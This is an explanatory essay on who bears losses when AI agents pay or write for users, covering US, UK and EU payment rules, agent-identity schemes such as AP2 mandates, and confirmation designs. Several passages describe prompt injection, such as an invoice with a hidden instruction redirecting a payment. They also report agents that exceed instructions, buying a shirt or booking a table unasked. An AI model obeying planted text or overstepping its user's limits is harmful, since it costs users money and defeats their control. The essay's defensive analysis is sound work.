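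In a prompt injection attack, the stranger who planted the text is a person. Ana gave him neither her password nor any authority, and she could argue that he initiated the transfer through her agent. The bank would answer that the agent's company initiated it and that the stranger never had the password. CFPB guidance from 2021 treats a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker steals a consumer's login details from a third party and uses them. That would help Ana if the stranger got the agent to reveal her password and then logged in himself, but it would help less if the agent made the payment.

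Ana's position is strongest if the assistant was fake. The Consumer Bankers Association describes a spoofed app that poses as a payment agent to collect bank credentials, which fits the comment on access devices obtained through fraud. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a bank lawyer, considers a harder case, in which an agent buys 260 chicken nuggets. Lande asks whether the consumer was fraudulently induced to hand over her card details on the premise that the agent would never buy 260 of anything. Fraud ordinarily requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest company with an unreliable product would probably not have committed it. The consumer would also have to show that she got no benefit, which would be difficult if she ate the nuggets. Ana's transfer went to the wrong payee, so she got no benefit unless she happened to owe that payee money.

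### Who bears Ana's $4,800

Ana bears the whole loss if she told the agent to make this transfer and later regretted it, because the agent had actual authority. She probably also bears it if she gave a company's agent her login and it misunderstood her or sent a payment she had asked it only to prepare.

If a fake assistant stole her login and made the transfer, she bears $50 and the bank bears $4,750. If she reports late, she bears up to $50 for the early transfers plus whatever the thief takes after the two business days and before she reports, up to a total of $500. With a single transfer on the first night, the second amount is zero and her share stays at $50. If the thief takes another $700 on the fourth business day and she still hasn't called the bank, the sum is $750 and the limit reduces her share to $500, provided the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the second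 theft.

A separate deadline expires 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows the transfer. A consumer who misses it can be liable for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented, but missing it doesn't make her liable for the original $4,800. The Consumer Bankers Association summarises this loosely as uncapped liability.

She bears none of the loss if she had already told the bank that the agent's company could no longer make transfers. The exclusion no longer applies after she gives notice, and the $50 limit counts only transfers made before then. She can give notice in person, by telephone or in writing, and it takes effect once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no employee reads her message. Wells Fargo reportedly demands that customers keep and produce proof of revocation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule, though keeping proof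 is still wise. She may also owe nothing if the bank never gave her the disclosures that the regulation requires, or if her account agreement sets a lower limit.

| What happened | Ana bears | The bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| She asked for the transfer and regretted it | $4,800 | $0 |
| A company's agent, using the login she gave it, made a mistake or ignored her instructions | Probably $4,800 | Probably $0 |
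| A stranger's planted text made the agent pay, and the company counts as the initiator | $4,800 | $0 |
| The same attack, but the stranger counts as the initiator | At most $50 | At least $4,750 |
| A fake assistant stole her login and made one transfer that night | $50 | $4,750 |
| She knew of the theft for more than two business days before the transfer and stayed silent | $500 | $4,300 |
| She told the bank beforehand that the company's authority had ended | $0 | $4,800 |

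Who bears the loss can depend on the method of payment. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that a different federal rule applies to credit cards, which limits the cardholder's liability to $50 but does not protect her against someone with apparent authority to use the card. The card networks go further than either rule and promise zero liability for unauthorised payments. Newer payment systems, including some that use cryptocurrency, may not offer this protection, and an agent looking for the lowest fee might choose one of them. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, expects these private design choices to determine how people dispute agents' payments long before courts or legislatures settle the law.

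### The same transfer from a business account

If Ana ran a small company and her agent paid the $4,800 from the company's account, Regulation E would not apply. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted, governs most such transfers and protects the bank much better than Regulation E does.

Under section 4A-202, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a one-time code. A payment order that passes the procedure takes effect as the customer's order, "whether or not authorized", if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith. Judges assess reasonableness by looking at the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the practice of similar banks.

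Under Section 4A-203, the customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. This would rarely help after a prompt injection attack, because the attacker reached the bank through the company's own agent, and the section applies regardless of whether the customer was at fault. Ana's company would therefore lose the full $4,800, whereas Ana might lose only $50 as a consumer.

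Two appeals court decisions show how much depends on the bank's security procedure. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves with stolen credentials took about $589,000 from a building company. The bank's software had flagged the transfers as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings, and the court found the procedure commercially unreasonable. Another court sided with the bank in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), where thieves took $440,000 from a company that had turned down a system requiring two people to approve each payment.

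By the same logic, a bank that offered businesses a separate login for agents, with a low payment limit, would have a strong case against a customer that declined the offer. A company would gain little from accepting two-person approval if it gave both logins to the same agent.

### Fraud that deceives the agent and not its user

The UK has gone further than the US in making banks pay for scams. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000, and suggests that regulators could use the scheme as a model for payments by AI agents. It warns that payment firms' total exposure could be large because agents can authorise many payments quickly, and advises the firms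 to consider contracts that share the risk with the agents' developers.

The existing scheme may not cover agents. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary by Arzu Abbasova from 2 December 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the agent complies without the owner approving or clicking on anything.

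The business could seek its money back in two ways. The first is to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. But the payer can consent in advance, and the bank will say she did so when she set up the agent. Abbasova replies that permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than freedom to choose whom to pay. The rules don't specify which of these a customer gives when she sets up an agent.

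The second way is the reimbursement scheme, which covers very small businesses as well as consumers. It applies when a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying, and here the fraudster deceived only software. A payment can therefore seem to fall outside both remedies, the first because it looks authorised and the second because no person was deceived. But a fraudster who lies to a company's bookkeeper has surely deceived the company, even if its owner never saw the invoice, and it would be odd for the company to lose this protection by replacing the bookkeeper with software. The regulator could remove any doubt by adding AI agents to the definition.

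Even then, the scheme would cover only fraud. If Ana lived in Leeds and her agent confused two payees with similar names, the scheme would not cover her loss.

### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

Both sides often appeal to an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, which lowers the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

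An American court applied similar reasoning to a hacked email account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), an Indiana car dealer agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from an Ohio dealer for about $736,000. A hacker broke into the email account of the Ohio dealer's sales manager and sent the buyer wiring instructions. The buyer paid the hacker and collected the cars. The trial court ordered the buyer to pay again, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed and sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the fraud. The loss would then fall on the dealer better placed to prevent it. If both had been careless, the trial court could divide the loss between them.

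As in Ana's case, the recipient acted on a message from a genuine account whose owner hadn't written it. People who favour charging institutions can cite the buyer's failure to telephone and check the wiring instructions, while those who favour charging account holders can cite the hacking of the seller's mailbox. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, and it concerned a sale between businesses. For a consumer's bank transfer, Regulation E sets fixed rules instead of comparing the parties' fault.

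The reply that the user could most easily have prevented the loss is a serious one, because Ana could have kept the agent out of her bank account and lost only some convenience. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a November banking conference discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The Consumer Bankers Association adds that banks may see little of how outside agents behave. Their fraud models, which were trained on human customers, may also misjudge payments by software.

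But the bank doesn't need to know Ana's instructions to notice an unusual payment. Holding a first transfer to an unknown payee is a small burden and would stop some mistakes as well as some fraud. If Ana did give the agent access, careful instructions might not have been enough, given how often agents overstepped in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Which party could most easily have prevented the loss depends on what caused it. If the agent misread a vague request, Ana could have prevented the loss by writing a clearer one. If the agent ignored a setting that required her approval, its maker was better placed to prevent the loss than either Ana or the bank. It is therefore hard to justify a rule that always charges the same party solely on the ground that this party could most easily have prevented the loss. But deciding each case separately could cost more than the $4,800 in dispute,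 which is a good reason for fixed rules like those in Regulation E, even if they sometimes charge the wrong party.

The dispute between Ana and her bank largely leaves out the agent's maker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that handle money, warns that without clear liability no single party has enough reason to invest in comprehensive protection. Ana could sue the maker, but participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms. A bank that had refunded thousands of customers could afford to sue, or could refuse access to agents whose makers won't share the cost. This leverage is perhaps the best argument for making the bank bear the loss first, even when the maker is to blame.

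Regulation E may already apply to some makers directly. The Oklahoma Bankers Association (OBA, 2022) describes CFPB guidance on payment apps that don't hold the consumer's money. If such an app issues its own login for making transfers and has no agreement with the bank, the app's provider takes on duties under section 1005.14. An agent with its own login might meet the same test. That could matter to Ana, because the regulation also requires providers to correct an "incorrect" transfer. Her bank's transfer was arguably correct because the bank carried out the order it received, but a maker that was told to pay one person and paid another would have a harder time arguing that its transfer was correct.

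### Regulators examine the banks' terms

Wells Fargo's arbitration clause may keep customers' challenges out of court, but it doesn't bind a regulator. On 7 December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described reports that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for AI agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California, one of those regulators, was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. An examination is an early step and doesn't mean the state has found a violation.

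Federal regulators have shown less interest in new rules. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, according to Chargeflow, although he also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. In *CA Businesses Will Face New Era of Financial Scrutiny in 2026* (2026), Covington expected California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation to become more active as federal authorities gave lower priority to some consumer finance enforcement.

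The department's powers have been growing. Assembly Committee on Banking and Finance's *SB 825* (2025) describes a bill to clarify that the department can act against unfair, deceptive and abusive practices by state licensees that were otherwise exempt from California's consumer finance law. The bill has since become law, but it may not help much here because the six large banks known to have changed or announced such terms have national charters, and federal law restricts what states can do to national banks.

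Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The banks can argue that customers could avoid the injury by keeping agents out of their accounts. A regulator can answer that a customer who uses a reputable assistant has no reasonable way to avoid an attack hidden in an invoice. The terms might also be deceptive if they lead customers to believe they have lost their Regulation E rights. Wells Fargo's reported exception for applicable law gives the bank a defence, but few customers could work out from it that a stolen login should cost them $50.

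## The view that agents should identify themselves and carry proof of permission

Ana and her bank would have less to argue about if the bank had known, before it paid, that an agent had ordered the transfer and what Ana had allowed it to do. Some institutions already require this kind of information about human helpers. The US Social Security Administration, for example, requires a signed notice from a claimant before it deals with a representative.

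Suppose every institution refused an agent's message unless it came with a signed record of what the user had authorised. If Ana had told the agent to resign for her, the record would show it, and she couldn't later blame the software. If she had asked only for a draft, or if text planted by a stranger had caused the agent to send the email, no record would cover a resignation, and the employer would reject the email before anyone lost anything. Account holders could then be liable for losses from acts within the record, and institutions for losses from acts they accepted without one. Misunderstandings would still cause trouble, but Ana would have had a chance to read the record before approving it.

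*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. It calls the current practice impersonation and argues for delegation, in which an agent proves that it has limited permission and can be told apart from the user.

A message could carry proof of three separate facts: that an agent sent it, whose agent it was, and that the user permitted this particular act. Recipients can easily mistake proof of one for proof of another. A bank may know that a payment order came from a reputable company's agent without knowing which customer the agent works for. Even if it knows that the agent works for Ana, it can't infer that she permitted a $4,800 payment.

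### Signed web requests

A program that visits a website usually identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a signature that websites can check. The draft comes from the Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The scheme has four steps.

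1. The agent's maker creates a pair of keys, as for DKIM, and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key. It adds the address of the public key and the times at which the signature starts and expires.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the website knows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It can recognise the same agent next time and decide whether to admit, limit or block it.

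A valid signature doesn't prove who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request. It must cover the name of the website and the address of the key, but it needn't cover the contents of the request. If it doesn't, anyone who copies the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent may also sign a digest of the contents. If Ana's agent didn't do this, the bank couldn't use the signature to show that the agent had ordered a transfer of $4,800 rather than $48.

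The scheme also avoids naming the user. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people because websites could use the keys to track them. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), lets an agent publish a card describing its identity and purpose, but the agent's operator writes the card.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

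A bank that runs Ana's account can learn more, because it can issue the agent's token itself. An on-behalf-of token works like this.

1. Ana signs in and approves a set of permissions, such as viewing balances.
2. The agent proves its own identity with credentials separate from hers.
3. The bank's authorisation server issues a signed token that names Ana as the user and the agent as the "actor", and lists the permissions and the expiry time.
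4. When the agent makes a request, the bank checks the token, records both names and refuses anything outside the permissions.

Giving AI agents their own identities and proof of permission would treat them roughly as Wells Fargo already treats human delegates, who have their own logins and limits. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain that a token carrying this proof can be used to trace a permission back to a person or company with legal standing. They also cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Others run them on shared keys or credentials inherited from people.

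The method is much less reliable when one agent passes work to another. Each handover should narrow the permissions, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of handovers. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an individual's IETF draft, would have added the task, its limits and the delegation chain to the token. It was due to expire in August.

A permission to make payments can also be as broad as a permission to send mail. It might cover both the rent and a transfer to a stranger. If Ana gives the agent her password or lets it work in her open browser, the bank never issues the agent a token. South warns that agents that operate the screen bypass all the usual controls on programming interfaces.

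### Credentials that outsiders can check

The leasing company has no account for Ana, so it can't issue her agent a token. It would need something closer to a letter of authority, which it could check without knowing her. A verifiable credential is a digital version of such a letter, signed by an issuer that the recipient trusts.

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for agents that deal with other agents. A controller creates the agent's keys and registers an identifier for it on a blockchain, where anyone can look up the public key. An issuer then checks facts about the agent, such as its capabilities, and signs a credential containing them. When the agent presents the credential, the recipient sends it a fresh random number to sign, so a thief can't replay an old presentation. The recipient then checks the agent's signature and the issuer's.

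In tests on an experimental blockchain, delays lasted seconds and fees stayed below one dollar. Xu and colleagues also had the recipient test the agent's current state, because a credential issued last month can't show whether the agent still has the context and abilities it had then.

None of this necessarily identifies the person behind the agent. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a key proves only that someone holds it, not who is operating the agent or which program is running. They propose checking the owner's biometrics, recording the link between owner and agent on a blockchain, and proving mathematically that the agent ran its registered code. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) also tie each agent to an accountable human in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, with permissions that expire.

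These are research proposals, and a small leasing company is unlikely to adopt them soon. They would help most against an impostor who sets up an agent in Ana's name. They would help less if her own agent signed a lease she didn't want because, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

### One payment, from the user's rule to the merchant's check

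Payment companies have gone furthest towards proving that a user permitted a particular act. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2 calls its signed authorisation records "mandates". The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a particular gold trainer in women's size 9 and lets an agent buy it while she is away.

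1. The agent drafts two mandates from her request. The checkout mandate allows one pair of these shoes from one named merchant. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to the same merchant. Both expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, which stops other programs from using them.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app, shows her the drafts. This part must run on ordinary code and not on a language model. Once she approves, it returns the signed mandates to the agent.
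3. The agent finds the shoes, and the merchant sends back a signed offer of one pair for $199.
4. The agent prepares final versions of both mandates for this offer and signs them with its own key. They include a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the merchant's offer. If anyone changes the price or the item, the fingerprint no longer matches.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate. The payee is correct and $199 is below $200, so it releases a payment credential for this purchase.
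6. The merchant traces the signatures on the checkout mandate back to the user's approval, compares the fingerprint with its own offer, and checks the item, quantity and seller against her limits. It must reject the mandate if it meets a limit that it doesn't understand.
7. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this purchase. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

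If the shoes cost $201, the payment would fail at step 5. If the agent ordered two pairs, the merchant would refuse at step 6. AP2 is built on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent might still choose badly, but checks outside the language model keep the agent within the user's limits.

A mandate that named Ana's landlord as the only payee would have stopped a $4,800 payment to anyone else, provided the bank checked it. But AP2 began with card purchases from merchants, and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers among later additions.

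The limit on repeated purchases is weaker than the limit on price. Under the rules, an agent may use the same mandate for a second purchase only if it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. AP2 relies on ordinary code in the agent's own software to enforce this. The card company and the payment processor may also reject a duplicate, but they don't have to.

Who signs for the user also matters. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential, and her wallet uses it to sign the mandate. In the second, the agent's maker shows her the mandate and signs it with the maker's own key. If she later says she never saw the mandate, the maker's signature can't prove her wrong. But it does identify the company that vouched for her approval, which would give the merchant and the bank good reason to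 make that company pay if she never gave it.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts as evidence of what each of them saw. The protocol does not specify how to resolve disputes, how long to keep the records or how to retrieve them. A user who discovers a problem six months later may therefore have to rely on whatever records the companies chose to keep.

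### A valid token and an unwanted shirt

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), republished by Fortune in August, describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer's record shows an order through her account, the agent company's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task she set.

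The agent may have used a valid token. The user could have given the agent access to her shopping account weeks earlier, including permission to check out. The retailer can see that the token allows a purchase, but it can't see her instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent's maker.

Luitel suggests attaching a short-lived reference number to the task and including it in every company's records. The agent's maker would turn the request into specific limits, show them to the user for approval and sign them. The retailer would check the limits before accepting the order. The maker would also keep the user's original words, so that investigators could tell whether it had translated them badly.

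AP2 provides some of this, but it would stop the shirt purchase only if the retailer required a mandate. An agent logged in as the user could go through the ordinary checkout, and the retailer would mistake it for her. AP2 also defines a reply that recipients can send if they don't support mandates, which an agent may treat as a signal to use a route not designed for agents. Unless a retailer can recognise undeclared agents, it would have to require mandates from everyone, including people shopping without an agent.

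US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Luitel, it would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's permission. But it would not expressly require records that connect the agent's maker, the retailer and the payment service. NIST's draft plan, from February, starts with agents inside organisations and leaves open whether to later address public-facing or individual agents such as Ana's.

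AP2 suggests that its model could extend beyond payments, and anyone may define new types of mandate. The model would suit a lease well, because Ana could limit the equipment, the monthly price and the length of the contract. A resignation would be a poor fit because it has no price to cap, and few people would give software standing permission to resign for them within certain limits. A useful mandate would probably have to contain the actual letter, so approving it would amount to confirming a single act.

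### What ordinary email could show

Ana's agent sent her resignation by email, which these schemes barely cover. Web Bot Auth applies only to web requests. Her mail provider received the agent's token but did not pass it to her employer. The agent could attach a verifiable credential, but without software to check it, the employer would see only an unfamiliar attachment.

Email already has two fields that could carry some of this information. Under RFC 5322, the standard for the format of internet messages, the From field names the author and the Sender field names whoever is responsible for sending the message. In the standard's example, a secretary sends a message for someone else, with the secretary's address in Sender and the other person's in From. A 1982 version of the standard explicitly allowed the sender to be a system or process, so an AI agent fits reasonably well.

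If a message has no Sender field, the standard treats the author as the sender, so when Ana's agent leaves the field out, she appears to have sent the resignation herself. Microsoft's office mail software already names a human assistant alongside a manager if the assistant has permission to "send on behalf" of the manager. If the assistant has permission to "send as" the manager, only the manager's name appears, as only Ana's does on her agent's email.

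The agent would need its own address to use the Sender field. The field also wouldn't prove much, because DMARC checks the domain in the From field, not the Sender field. A secretary's name in the Sender field has never shown that the author approved the text.

RFC 3834, a 2004 standard on automatic replies, defines another field, Auto-Submitted. Mail software can set it to "auto-generated" for messages such as scheduled reports, or to "auto-replied" for replies such as out-of-office notices. The field helps recipients filter automatic mail and stops two responders from answering each other forever. Ana's employer could learn from it that software had sent the resignation, but not whose software it was or what she had allowed it to do.

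Makers of agents also have reason to avoid marking messages this way. Under the same standard, automatic responders shouldn't answer marked messages, so an agent that marked all its mail might never receive an out-of-office reply. Some recipients might also filter its messages out.

As of early December 2026, no large mail or agent provider appears to have documented using either field for mail that an agent sends from a user's own account. For example, the settings for Claude in Gmail control whether the user approves a message, not what the recipient sees.

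Mail providers could identify agents more credibly than agents could identify themselves. Ana's provider issued the token, so it knows which registered program submitted her resignation. It could add that program's name to the email's headers and sign that line with DKIM. The employer's mail software could then display a notice without relying on the agent's honesty. This method would miss an agent that typed the email in Ana's browser, and it would label some harmless mail-merge programs. Still, a notice on the resignation would give Ana's manager a reason to call her that the manager doesn't have now.

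| Scheme | An agent sent it | Whose agent it is | The user permitted this act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Yes | No, only where its key is published | No |
| On-behalf-of token | Yes | Yes, to the service that checks it | Only in broad categories |
| Verifiable credential | Yes, if the issuer certifies it | Only if the issuer has checked | Only if the credential covers the act |
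| AP2 mandate signed by the agent | Yes | Through the user's credential or the maker's word | Yes, within the stated limits |
| Sender field | Only if the sender is honest | Suggested by the From field, not proved | No |
| Auto-Submitted field | Only that software sent it, if marked honestly | No | No |

### Whether the law requires an agent to identify itself

The most prominent legal duty comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Daws's *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (2026) reports that it applies to both providers and deployers of AI. TIC's en la Web's *El AI Act te obliga a decir «soy una IA»* (2026) reports that the European Commission published guidelines on 20 July and that the duty became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

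Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Suppose Ana lived in Spain and her agent emailed a clerk at a benefits office from her address. The clerk is a natural person, and the email would give no obvious sign of AI. If the agent then answered the clerk's questions, the duty would plausibly apply.

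A single message withdrawing an appeal is a harder case. The agent's maker could argue that the product interacts directly with Ana, and that the clerk only reads the result. This argument seems weak if the maker advertises the product for handling correspondence with other people. It is stronger for a general assistant that happens to have access to a mailbox.

Other parts of the article help less. Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-detectable mark on AI-generated text. The mark might show that AI wrote the withdrawal, but it would be the same if Ana had asked a chatbot for a draft and sent it herself. The duty to label text openly covers text published to inform the public, so it does not apply to an email to a clerk.

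Ana herself would probably have no duty to tell the clerk, because people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers under the Act. Her agent's maker could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 50 doesn't make an undisclosed message invalid. Even with a fully compliant disclosure, the clerk would learn only that AI was involved, not whether Ana had allowed the agent to withdraw her appeal.

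US law has no general equivalent. California's 2018 bot law, as enacted, prohibits the deceptive use of undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes on public-facing websites and apps, so it does not cover a private resignation email.

### Dishonest agents, privacy and people who need help

The most obvious objection is that dishonest operators won't identify their agents. Meunier and Major accept this. Their scheme is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, and nothing stops an operator from abandoning one address and moving to another. They also insist that websites can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since most web requests don't have one.

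But much of the trouble in Ana's case comes from an ordinary commercial agent, not a criminal's. Its maker has a reputation to protect, and a law could require the maker to identify its agents. A more serious problem is that if banks block agents that identify themselves and can't recognise those that don't, makers who want to keep their customers have a reason not to identify their agents. An institution that wants agents to identify themselves should therefore give those that do a workable way to use its services, perhaps with lower payment limits.

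The employer needs to know whose agent wrote to it, but a permanent identifier could compromise Ana's privacy by letting companies track her from her bank to her doctor. Luitel would limit this tracking by giving each task its own temporary number, visible only to the companies involved. AP2 lets the agent reveal only the limits a merchant needs to check, so a shop needn't learn which other shops the user was considering. The proposal by Lin and colleagues is much more intrusive because it would make the link between owner and agent publicly searchable. A signed record also makes it harder for users to deny having looked for something, which may be reasonable for a lease but would be excessive for a question to a medical helpline.

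Requiring agents to identify themselves could also exclude people who depend on them. Someone who can't type, or who struggles with official English, may use an agent for nearly every letter. If a benefits office delays or rejects letters from agents, it slows the system for the people who most need the help. Even marking the letters could reveal a disability that the person would rather keep private. US disability law requires public agencies to make reasonable modifications for disabled people, which would make a blanket ban difficult. A better rule would ask for proof of permission only for serious steps, such as withdrawing an appeal, and would accept a phone call instead.

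Small developers and people who run open-source agents face a related difficulty. AP2 notes that when makers vouch for their own users, each recipient has to decide which makers to trust. A bank may bother to approve five large companies but not a program that Ana runs on her own computer. Credentials from a bank or a government could avoid this, since the same credential would work with any agent.

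Ana may still permit things she does not want. Suppose she signs a record letting her agent lease equipment for up to 12 months at up to $300 a month, expecting it to compare several offers first. The agent signs the first one it finds. Every signature is valid and the lease is within her limits, so the leasing company has done nothing wrong. She now owes $3,600, and the record she signed is the best evidence against her. That may be fair if she read the limits and could easily have narrowed them, but it is less fair if the agent drafted them broadly and she approved the record along with twenty others that day. South expects people to face thousands of such requests and to start approving them by reflex.

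## The view that consequential messages should wait for the person's confirmation

When Ana let her agent lease equipment within set limits, she gave her approval before any particular lease existed. Advocates of confirmation would have her approve each lease after the agent had chosen the machine and filled in the form. The agent could still search, compare and draft on its own, but it couldn't sign a contract, pay a stranger, resign for her or withdraw her appeal until she had reviewed and approved the final version.

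Confirmation would have prevented most of the trouble over Ana's resignation. Whether the agent had misunderstood her, overstepped or been hijacked, she would have seen an email giving up her job and rejected it. Her employer would never have received it, so nobody would have hired a replacement or argued about who should pay for one. If Ana had told the agent to resign for her, she would have had a last chance to reconsider, and her approval would have supplied the intent that matters in law.

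Rules that hold the account holder or the institution liable mostly decide who pays after something has gone wrong, though they also give someone a reason to be careful. Confirmation stops the error before the message leaves Ana's provider, so it works with ordinary email. Her employer doesn't have to install anything, whereas it would to check a signed authorisation record.

Confirmation can matter even for small errands. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, describes how Jason Yeh, an investor, asked the Instinct assistant to look for restaurants with a free table for dinner. The assistant went ahead and reserved one, and he ended up with a $200 charge for cancelling, which he could have avoided if it had asked him first. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, argues that permission to read an inbox shouldn't automatically include permission to send email from it.

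### From a draft to a sent message

Somebody first has to decide which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company did this for Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser. It sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. Applied to Ana's accounts, the same two questions might produce these rules:

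| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Send at once: accepting a lunch invitation | Send after a delay: a blunt reply to a colleague |
| **Much at stake** | Act, then notify her: moving savings between her own accounts | Wait for approval: a resignation, a payment to a new payee, a lease, a withdrawn appeal |

Ordinary code can do some of the sorting, because it can recognise every payment and electronic signature by type. A resignation is harder to recognise, since it is a few ordinary sentences to a manager Ana emails every day. A language model could spot it by reading the text. But the model that wrote the email is a poor choice, because planted text that can make it send a resignation can also make it label the message as routine. A separate model that reads only the outgoing message would be safer. The designer should have it flag any uncertain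 case for Ana to confirm, since she could lose her job if it misses a resignation, and an unnecessary check takes her only a few seconds.

Ana then needs to see the message itself, with the recipient's full address, any amount and payee, the complete text and the attachments. A summary is not enough, because an agent that had misunderstood her remark about the committee might summarise the resignation as "telling them you're leaving at the end of the month", and Ana, still thinking of the committee, would approve it.

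Something other than the agent should also write and display the confirmation request, because a hijacked agent can describe a payment to a stranger as this month's rent. AP2's trusted surface serves this purpose. If the approval button is on a web page, an agent that works in the browser may be able to click it, so approval should also require something the agent can't supply, such as Ana's fingerprint on a phone it doesn't control.

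Finally, the approval must apply only to what Ana saw. EU payment rules have required this for most remote electronic payments since September 2019. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working. Bankers call this dynamic linking. A mail provider could do much the same for a resignation.

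1. The provider's server holds the finished email and computes a hash of the recipients, text and attachments.
2. It sends the email to Ana's phone, which displays it and computes the hash again.
3. Ana approves with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the hash with a key that the agent can't use.
4. Just before sending, the server recomputes the hash. If the agent has added a recipient or changed a word, the two no longer match and the server refuses to send.
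5. The server accepts each approval only once and only for a short time, so the agent can't reuse it for a second copy.

Binding an approval to a payee doesn't prove that the payee is the right one, and an account number means little to most people. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account and warn the customer of a mismatch before they pay. That would have helped Ana if her agent had entered the right name with the wrong account number. But if the agent had picked the wrong person, the name and number would have matched, and Ana would have had to notice the wrong name herself.

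For less serious messages, a delay may be enough. Gmail already lets users cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after they send it. That helps someone who spots a typo right away, but it is too short for an agent that works while its user sleeps. A provider could instead hold the agent's mail until a set time the next morning and show the user a list of what is about to go out.

If the user doesn't respond, a message with an undo period is sent, while one that needs confirmation is not. If Ana spent two days in hospital, a mistaken resignation would go out at the end of a 24-hour hold. But waiting for her approval can also do harm. Suppose her benefits appeal were due at midnight and the agent had prepared it but couldn't reach her. She might lose the chance to appeal, although she could have withdrawn the appeal later if she hadn't wanted it. A sensible design would let the agent file an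 appeal she had asked for, but make it wait for her confirmation before withdrawing one.

### When the recipient checks

Ana's employer can't tell a resignation she confirmed from one she never saw, so it may want to ask her directly before it tells payroll or advertises her job.

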